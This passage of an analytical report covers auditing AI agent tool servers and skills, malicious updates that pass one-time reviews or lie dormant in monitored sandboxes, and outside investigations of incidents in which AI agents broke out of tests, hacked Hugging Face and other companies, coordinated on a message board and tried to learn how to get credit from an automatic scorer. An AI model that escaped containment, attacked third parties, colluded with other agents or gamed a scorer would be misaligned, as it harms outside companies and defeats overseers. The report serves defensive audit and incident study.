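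This still allows for as many as 24 cases in the logged runs. If the office can't accept that, its reviewers could read all 38,000. At the same sensitivity, they would miss a single case 20% of the time, but if there were two, they would miss both only 4% of the time. If they again found nothing, the office could be 95% confident that the logged runs contained no more than one case.

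## How long does an audit's result hold?

A finding about the expenses office's components can go out of date overnight, unlike the finding about its runs from March to August, which are already over. An auditor who approves the mail tool server on 31 August has examined one set of files, on one machine, used by agents with one model, and any of these may be different on 1 September.

When a system has many components, at least one will almost certainly change soon after the audit. Suppose the office has 12 tool servers and each has a 5% chance of changing each month. The chance that none has changed is 54% after one month and 2.5% after six. A change may be harmless, but nobody has checked the version now running.

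### What can change

A version number is a poor guide to whether a component has changed. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that a tool server at the security company Corelight ran with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks, although its configuration named one fixed release. The configuration fixed the server's own version but not the packages it relied on, and the program that started the server fetched them again whenever it rebuilt the environment. Of the 69 packages, 23 changed, including one for cryptography. An auditor who compared the configuration file with last month's copy would have found no difference.

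A supplier that hosts a tool server can replace the server's code without the customer installing anything, and can rewrite the tool descriptions that agents read. A skill may send an agent to a web page for current tax rates, and the page's owner can change it at any time. The company that runs a model gateway may switch to a newer model, which can make a system safer or less safe because resistance to prompt injection varies between versions.

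Changes outside the system can also make an audit's result out of date. Irregular's name check missed a domain that already existed, but even a perfect check can't rule out that someone registers the name the next day. Domains can also lapse, and whoever registers a lapsed domain can answer any agent that still connects to it. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found expired domains among 15,465 public tool servers.

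A component can become unsafe even if it doesn't change. Anthropic published an example tool server for controlling a web browser, which its maintainers archived in May 2025. Researchers at Glow Labs have since found a flaw in it that lets an attacker run commands on the user's machine, and the maintainers don't plan to fix it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports more than 17.3 million downloads of this and other abandoned tool servers since July 2025. An auditor who checked the installed version against known flaws before Glow Labs' discovery would have found nothing wrong.

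### Refused as new, accepted as an update

The gap between what an auditor examined and what an agent runs can open in four steps:

1. The auditor examines version 1 of a tool and finds it harmless.
2. The firm records its approval under the tool's name and lets the tool read a folder of claims.
3. The publisher releases version 2.
4. An agent calls the tool by the same name, and version 2 runs with the permission the firm gave to version 1.

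In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this gap in seven programs that run agents, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. They wrote a harmless tool for tidying text, then updates that still tidied text but also did something the user had not requested, such as sending a fake password to a test server. A reviewer built on a language model read the code before the tool's first use.

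When the researchers submitted a malicious version first, the reviewer blocked it in all 105 test rounds. When they submitted the harmless version first and updated it later, the attack succeeded in 2,098 of 2,100 tasks. (The paper's abstract gives a lower rate of 97.6%, which may include tests with other models and tools.) Users would have had little reason to suspect an attack, because they got their tidied text 99.6% of the time. The agent's model had no sign of it either, since the tool's name, description and inputs stayed the same.

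Kan and colleagues added the reviewer themselves and ran it only before first use, so the experiment shows what a single review can miss, but not how many firms rely on one.

When the same reviewer checked every update, it stopped 98.3% of the malicious ones while the code was readable, but only 6.7% after the researchers scrambled the code with a program that can also protect trade secrets. The researchers also tried accepting an update only if its file was similar enough to the approved one. When the limit was strict enough to block all three malicious updates, it also blocked 22 of 40 harmless ones. Loosening it enough to pass all 40 let two of the malicious updates through.

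Running the updates in a monitored sandbox gave better results. The monitor raised an alert in all 30 tests of malicious versions and in none of the 30 tests of harmless ones, even when the code was scrambled. But the researchers then wrote a malicious version that stayed inactive in that sandbox. It passed all ten tests there and attacked in all ten ordinary runs.

Kan and colleagues conclude that an approval should apply only to the exact code someone examined, including the packages it uses, and should lapse when any of that code changes. They also recommend separate limits on what a tool can do while it runs, because the approved code may be malicious. They tested existing defences but did not build the one they propose.

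### Tying approval to the exact files

Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, did build such a system for skills, called SIGIL. It gives each version of a skill an identifier:

identifier = *H*(content ‖ developer ‖ previous version ‖ time)

Here *H* computes a fingerprint and ‖ joins pieces of data, so changing one character of the skill produces a different identifier. A registry stores the content or its fingerprint, along with the audit report, the link to the previous version, and a list of the tools and data the skill may use. Nobody can alter these records without leaving a trace. Skills reach the agent only through a loader. The loader compares each skill with its record and checks that the user has allowed the permissions it requests.

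To test SIGIL, Shen and colleagues approved 50 clean skills and altered each in five ways. The loader blocked all 250 altered copies, as expected, since any alteration changes the fingerprint. Checking a skill took less than half a millisecond. Fetching its record and then checking it took 52 to 158 milliseconds on average, depending on the type of registry.

A harder test was to submit the same altered skills openly as new versions. SIGIL's audit process, in which several reviewers vote, rejected 95.1% of them. The other 4.9% would have received a valid approval, and the loader would have let them through from then on. If each attempt independently had that chance of approval, an attacker who submitted 14 altered versions would have about an even chance of getting at least one approved. SIGIL charges a fee for each submission, which makes repeated attempts more expensive but doesn't prevent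 them.

The fingerprint covers only the skill's own files. If the skill sends an agent to a web page, the page can change while the fingerprint stays the same. The permission check can't stop a skill from misusing access it legitimately needs. For example, an email skill could still send messages to the wrong person. Shen and colleagues also note that an approved skill may become risky as attackers develop new methods. They leave it to the registry's managers to decide when to audit skills again.

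### When there was never a clean version

Comparing files works only if the customer can see them and the earlier version was safe. A second OX study suggests that these conditions are often not met. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OX analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, tool servers and skills between July and October 2026. OX sells security products, so it has an interest in showing that the danger is large.

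OX could identify who owned the source code for 70% of the tool servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It also found that 67%, apparently of tool servers, ran on machines controlled by their publishers, where outsiders cannot verify the code. The article does not specify whether this figure covers all tool servers or only those OX flagged as suspicious. If it covers only the flagged ones, ordinary tool servers may be easier to check.

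The article also reports that 82% "were malicious in their first observed version". This can hardly be a share of all tool servers, and most likely refers to the components that OX judged malicious. It is unclear whether those were only tool servers or came from all four groups. The first version OX observed also may not be the first one published. If a component turned malicious in June and OX first saw it in July, OX would have counted it as malicious from the start.

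If 82% of malicious components were indeed harmful from their first version, a check that only compares versions could catch at most the other 18%. It would show no change in the rest, which an auditor could easily mistake for a sign that they were safe. The auditor therefore has to examine the first version's code, instructions and behaviour. Instructions matter because OX found harmful ones in 22% of flagged tool servers, compared with 16% that ran suspicious code when installed or loaded.

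The remaining 18% may still do much of the damage, because a component that starts clean has time to attract users. The malicious releases of LiteLLM, Cline and the Claude Code extension all appeared under names that people already trusted. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that one tool server, postmark-mcp, had 15 clean versions before its publisher added a line that sent data out. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied popular skills and waited for people to install the copies before adding instructions to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million installations, counting repeat installations by the same user. Removing the skills from the registry did not delete the copies people had already installed.

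A registry-wide scan can miss such a change if it checks only one version of each component. *Technical Report* (2026) describes a scan of ClawHub that confirmed 76 malicious skills but processed each skill once, however many versions it had. A similar scan of any of postmark-mcp's first 15 versions would have found nothing.

### Four ways to keep a result current

Firms can respond to changes in four main ways. They can pin a component, which means allowing only a fixed version of it. They can check a file's digital signature, which shows who released the file and whether anyone has altered it since. They can require approval on change, so that a new version can't run until someone has reviewed it, and they can use continuous monitoring to watch what components do.

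| Method | What it detects or blocks | What it can miss | Effect on security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning by fingerprint | Any change to the pinned files | Flaws already there, and changes to hosted code or web pages | Keeps them out until someone updates the pin |
| Signing | Files altered after release, or released without the right key | Malicious releases by the real publisher or someone with the stolen key | No delay |
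| Approval on change | Changes that the reviewer recognises as harmful | Disguised code, and changes the firm never sees | Delays them until the review ends |
| Continuous monitoring | Harmful actions, whatever caused them | Actions that look normal, and harm done before anyone responds | No delay |

Pinning works if it covers every package a server depends on. Corelight pinned five tool servers and started them 457 times over two weeks, and each server's list of packages stayed the same. But when it pinned one of them, 40 of the packages were already older than the versions an unpinned start would have fetched that day, and some of those 40 affected security. Someone therefore has to keep checking the pinned packages for newly discovered flaws. The Corelight director who ran the tests has the servers he maintains checked every night and updated the next morning if necessary.

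A firm could also wait a few days before installing any new release. This would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM, which PyPI deleted the same day. But waiting is dangerous when the release repairs a serious flaw. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that a working attack on one such flaw in Gitea, a program for hosting source code, was public the day after Gitea's makers repaired it. A sensible compromise is to delay routine releases and review urgent repairs at once. The review is still needed because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent repair.

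How far a signature can be trusted depends on who can get a signing key. The same Help Net Security article describes criminals who obtained valid signing certificates through shell companies and replaced each one when an authority cancelled it. Provenance records give an auditor more to check because they link a package to its source code and the system that built it. They could have exposed the bad LiteLLM releases, which the attackers uploaded without changing the source repository. npm made such records generally available in 2023, according to SecureWorld's opinion piece *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*. Many tool servers are ordinary npm or PyPI packages and can use the same records, so the piece goes too far in claiming that the AI agent ecosystem has none of these controls.

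Automated review of every change takes little time or money, but it can leave staff with many harmless updates to check. Of 53 agent projects in a survey by the security organisation OWASP, seven released updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours, or roughly 1,100 a year. At the costs Kan and colleagues measured, testing all of that project's releases in a sandbox would take about two minutes per release and cost under $8 a year in model fees. But their code reviewer failed to approve nine of 100 harmless updates with scrambled code. At that rate, if a project released updates this often and scrambled its code, staff would have to check about 100 harmless releases a year.

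### When to audit again

A full audit after every update would be impractical, so a firm needs to decide in advance which events call for which checks. A change of maintainer is one event to watch for. In 2018, an attacker took over as maintainer of event-stream, a popular npm package, and then added code to steal cryptocurrency. The change of maintainer was a warning sign that comparing earlier versions of the package could not have revealed.

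| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A component or a package beneath it changes | The new code, and what it can reach |
| A tool's description or permissions change | Every agent that uses the tool |
| A project gets a new owner, or someone steals its publishing key | Every release since then, including those already approved |
| The maintainers abandon a project | Known flaws, and whether the firm can replace it |
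| Someone publishes a new flaw or attack method | All components it could affect, even if they haven't changed |
| A supplier replaces a model | How the new model responds to attacks that worked before |
| A domain expires or changes hands | Every component that connects to it |

Some of these events happen without notice. If the office's payment tool server runs on its supplier's machines, the office can save the tool descriptions and compare them every day, but the supplier could change the code without changing the descriptions. The office therefore also needs to repeat its tests on a schedule, more often for the payment server than for one that only reads exchange rates. Even with weekly tests, a harmful change could go unnoticed for up to a week. A limit at the bank on how much money the payment agent can move with its token would cap the loss during that week, whatever code the supplier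 was running.

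## Who can audit a supplier, and who checks the audit?

The expenses office can test its supplier's payment server from outside, but it can't read the server's code or logs, or learn whether the server has failed for another customer. The supplier can find out all of this, but it may lose contracts if it reports a serious fault. The table compares what each party can see after an incident involving a shared supplier.

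| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see | What it has at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation that had the incident | Its own transcripts, prompts and alerts | The supplier's settings and other customers' runs | Its reputation, legal claims and delayed releases |
| The supplier | The settings of every customer's environment, and what ran there | How each customer trained and monitored its models | Its contracts |
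| The supplier's other customers | Their own runs | Whether anyone else has had a similar case | The cost of stopping work to search, and of what they might find |
| An outside investigator | Whatever the agreement allows | Anything outside the agreed scope | Its reputation and future access |

The companies that agents attack have records too, but these may not show who the attacker was. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, points out that in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases, the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and reviewed it only after something else drew attention to it. The firm overstates the case when it writes that the affected companies did not identify the activity themselves. Hugging Face detected its intrusion and had already contacted the FBI, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July, as a Hugging Face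 customer, it asked whether the intrusion had affected its data.

### Why one customer can't see a shared fault

Suppose a testing company runs 5,000 tests for each of four AI developers, and a fault in the company's environments causes an intrusion in one test in 10,000. Even if each developer recognises every intrusion in its own tests, it has only a 39% chance of finding one. There is about a 2% chance that all four find one, and a 69% chance that only one or two do.

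A developer that found no intrusions would probably conclude that its tests were safe, even though its environments had the same fault. A developer that found one couldn't easily tell whether to blame its model, its prompt or the testing company. Someone who could see all 20,000 tests would have an 86% chance of finding at least one intrusion, and could check whether intrusions from different developers' tests had anything in common.

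At the testing company Irregular, Claude Opus 4.7 and an OpenAI model each attacked a real website that shared a fictional target's name. Each developer could have treated its own incident as an unlucky coincidence. Comparing even a few details could have helped, because two such incidents at one company suggest a problem with how it chooses names.

An outside investigator can sometimes work with several developers at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. At least one environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company, had been open to the internet in January, a few weeks before the assessment began. But the pilot was about the risks from agents that developers use inside their own companies, so Irregular's environments were not its subject.

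### Why companies hesitate to share transcripts

Customers could find shared faults by exchanging transcripts, but transcripts can contain working passwords, as Cursor learned after attackers copied its session records. Transcripts can also help competitors. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let them read over a thousand unredacted transcripts but allowed them to publish only 30 excerpts of the models' raw reasoning, though their private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100. OpenAI also withheld some figures about the transcripts to protect its intellectual property.

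A testing company has its own secrets to protect. If its test scenarios leak, developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the tests then measure little. Customers may also worry that a shared transcript will be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

Giving the material to a trusted auditor reduces these risks but creates another place from which someone could steal it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. In one, in March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR investigated both with its security consultants and believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either.

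Companies can often find a shared fault without exchanging whole transcripts. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their cases by comparing credentials, an account and the name of a server. A testing company's customers could exchange the names of scenarios, the dates of affected runs and the outside addresses that models contacted, then search their own transcripts for matches. This would work less well for a fault in the models' behaviour, such as recklessness, which leaves no common address or name to search for.

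In one case, Anthropic published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack through PyPI so that others could build on its analysis. Outsiders can use the transcript to dispute Anthropic's account of what the model believed, but they can't use a transcript Anthropic selected to work out how many other incidents the company's search missed.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR published a proposal on 28 July for how outsiders should investigate incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that these investigations would cover which models were involved, how they reasoned, and whether they colluded or deceived anyone. They would also examine what in the models' training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned repairs would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner.

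The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation of the narrower kind. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After their draft reports pointed out problems with the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. Most of the transcripts they used came from the extra visits.

The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal. They covered the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether the models had hidden anything or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. It also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message board that agents had set up in May and their takeover of more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

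The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion had spread, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. Another company therefore can't learn from their report whether a similar intrusion is still possible at OpenAI, or whether the same training methods would cause trouble elsewhere.

Within these limits, the investigators had considerable access. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and could ask for more data, but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run experiments on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no evidence to the contrary.

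Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report describes them looking for material and solutions for their tasks. Many of the agents had tasks they believed were impossible. Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that would count as proof of success, but they expected the scorer to reject a code obtained in the wrong way.

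The difference affects which repair would help. A developer who thought the agents were trying to get the answers might store the answers somewhere safer. That would do little about agents that already have the answers and are trying to find out how to get credit for them.

Other evidence supports parts of the investigators' account. For example, Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents on 13 July, and the transcripts also show them losing access that day. OpenAI's report is weaker support because it is based partly on the investigators' work, so where the two reports match, they aren't always independent findings. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims.

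OpenAI retained CrowdStrike, by contrast, as one of several experts assisting its outside lawyers, and used it to validate key findings and suggest changes to technology and procedures. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers after a security incident, partly because this can help keep the work confidential in a later lawsuit. CrowdStrike may well have examined matters that METR and Redwood could not, but the public apparently has to rely on OpenAI's account of what CrowdStrike confirmed.

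### What METR has published about Anthropic

Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless the two organisations extend it. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. This access is broader than METR's access at OpenAI because METR can look for earlier signs of the same behaviour. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

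The arrangement helped before METR had reported anything, because preparing material for METR led Anthropic to the runs that its July search had missed. Having to hand over complete records can lead a company to find gaps in its own search.

METR has since published three reports on Anthropic, but none is about these incidents. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, and two November reports covered Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the main November report as separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. METR does not seem to have reported on the incidents by December 2026, although eight weeks from the end of September would have ended in late November. Anthropic's statement that its search of 481 million transcripts found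 nothing else as serious is therefore still based on its own work.

METR could test that statement by planting cases and checking a random sample of the transcripts that the search did not flag. Each run must have sent requests to a Claude model, so METR could also look for missing runs by comparing the list of transcripts with Anthropic's records of those requests.

The reports that METR has published show how much its terms vary, even with one company.

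| Engagement | What METR worked from | What the company could do to the text | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face (August) | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and conversations with staff | Redact non-public information | Limited excerpts of raw reasoning and withheld some details |
| Anthropic, misalignment section of its risk report (October) | The internal risk report alone | Veto the review or redact any part | Redacted nothing |
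| Anthropic, speed of AI research (November) | About 11 weeks of access to internal data, with staff interviews | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

A lack of redactions can be a poor measure of openness, as the October review shows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight. They had no access to the data behind the document, and they expect different terms in future. The November work involved far more access and far more redactions, probably because there was more confidential material to remove.

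In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether their findings depended on the redacted material. A table lists the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to take on trust, though they still can't check it.

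Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the company's faster progress would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. This argument is reasonable for research methods, but it would justify fewer redactions in a report on the hacking incidents. The number of runs examined, how they were searched and the share of planted cases found would do little to help a competitor build a better model.

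### Who checks the investigators?

METR does not accept payment from the companies it assesses. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations, although AI companies have given it access to models and the computing credits to use them. At OpenAI, the investigators used credits worth about $400,000.

METR's need for future access may matter more than money. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a critical report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They write that this concern affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't know how the report would otherwise have read.

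There is some evidence that METR will disagree with a company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of such risks.

METR also tests models, so it could have the same faults as the companies it investigates. It said it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its tests, but it based that statement on its own initial scan. Someone else would need to see METR's transcripts to check the statement, and METR would have to protect the developers' secrets in them.

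A second team could check an investigation by reading the same transcripts without seeing the first team's conclusions. It should preferably use a different AI model to help, since METR and Redwood relied on one of the two models involved in the attack. The check would take less work if the second team reviewed only the most important findings and a random sample of the cases the first team dismissed.

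### Anthropic's conditions for test partners

Before the incidents, Anthropic relied largely on the configuration of the test environment to contain models. On 31 August, it published a set of practices and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. It had resumed outside cyber tests with the practices in place, and says it also follows them internally.

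By default, a test must run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the partner must confirm this before every evaluation. This rule would exclude a package proxy like OpenAI's unless the proxy sat inside the sealed environment and had no route to the internet. Without such a proxy, partners would have to install the necessary software in advance.

Before testing starts, the partner should have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. People should supervise this closely, and the sandbox should have no internet access and ideally sit inside a second sandbox. The model should be told to stop and report if it gets out. Anthropic recommends lengthy trials because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and each gives the model a chance to find a flaw.

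The partner also has to confirm that each task has a solution. Models that can't reach a target or complete a task often look for another way, which is how several of the incidents began. ExploitGym, the test in OpenAI's incident, might not have met this condition. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That is more than the 22% of tasks that no model had solved, perhaps because models solved some through other flaws. Solvability is hard to confirm for the most difficult tests, which are meant to find out whether a model can do something that nobody has done before.

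Every prompt must state which targets and actions the model may use, and must phrase limits as instructions. If the internet connection is open by mistake, "You should not access the internet" is still clear, but "You do not have internet access" is false and could lead a model to think that the real internet is part of the simulation. During the test, a monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes beyond its task, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

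Someone other than the partner could check each condition, but most checks require access to the partner's systems.

| Condition | How to check it | What the check would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Try to open an outside address from inside the sandbox | Settings that change after the check |
| Supervised attempts to escape | Repeat them with another team or model | Flaws that a longer attempt would find |
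| Solvable tasks | Run a known solution against the target | Targets that later go offline |
| Limits stated in every prompt | Read the prompts in the developer's records of requests to its model | Whether the model obeys them |
| Live monitoring | Stage a harmless breach without warning the monitoring staff | Breaches that look different |

Anthropic should be able to check the prompts without a partner's help, because they reach its models through its own service. To check the rest, it needs the partner to provide records or give someone access. An outside company whose systems a model might attack can't check any of them. The August announcement calls for a commitment from partners but does not mention independent inspections.

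The conditions also apply only to tests of Anthropic's models. A testing company could meet all of them for Anthropic and still leave an environment open when it tests another developer's model. If each developer sets different terms, the company may have to maintain several configurations, which makes mistakes more likely. A common minimum standard, with one inspection whose results all customers can read, would address both problems.

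Experts differ on how hard containment should be. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan also tests models, thought testers could follow every best practice and probably still need new ones. Mittelsteadt's view fits the incidents at Irregular, where a connection was open by mistake, but Fredrikson's better fits the incident at OpenAI, where agents found unknown flaws in a server meant to contain them.

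If a test still needs internet access, Anthropic says it will work with partners to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has decided to run future evaluations without an internet connection. The institute's own account describes tighter controls on internet access, which may allow exceptions.

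### Contracts and legal powers

A customer can obtain some rights by contract. Lowenstein Sandler advises organisations to check whether their agreements with model providers, testing companies and sandbox providers require the supplier to notify them of incidents that spread from its environment to theirs. The expenses office could also ask its payment supplier to keep records of every configuration, report similar failures at other customers, and allow an independent audit after an incident. A small office has little bargaining power, so it may get only a promise to be told about incidents.

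Contracts help less when the victim has no relationship with the supplier. The companies that Claude attacked were not part of Anthropic's tests, and at least two of them learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic contacted them. Inspecting the records without the owner's consent would require a legal power to demand them. US air-accident investigators can subpoena evidence from an airline, whereas METR had to agree its questions with OpenAI. ETV Bharat reports that President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

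The EU has a system for overseeing technology suppliers that many financial firms share. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to their supervisors. The European authorities can combine these registers to see how many firms depend on the same supplier, which no firm can see from its own contracts. They can designate a supplier as critical, and then demand documents, inspect its premises and impose daily penalties if it refuses to cooperate.

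DORA also requires contracts for critical or important services to give the financial firm, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor the right to inspect the supplier. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the firm and the supplier can agree on a different form of assurance. That option addresses one of the main objections to sharing transcripts, although it may be less thorough than a direct inspection.

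A similar register for AI developers would have shown that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all used Irregular. When Anthropic found its first three incidents, a regulator could have asked the other developers to search their own runs immediately. It could also have asked Irregular which environments had been open, and when. A law of this kind would also need to make suppliers record each run's settings.
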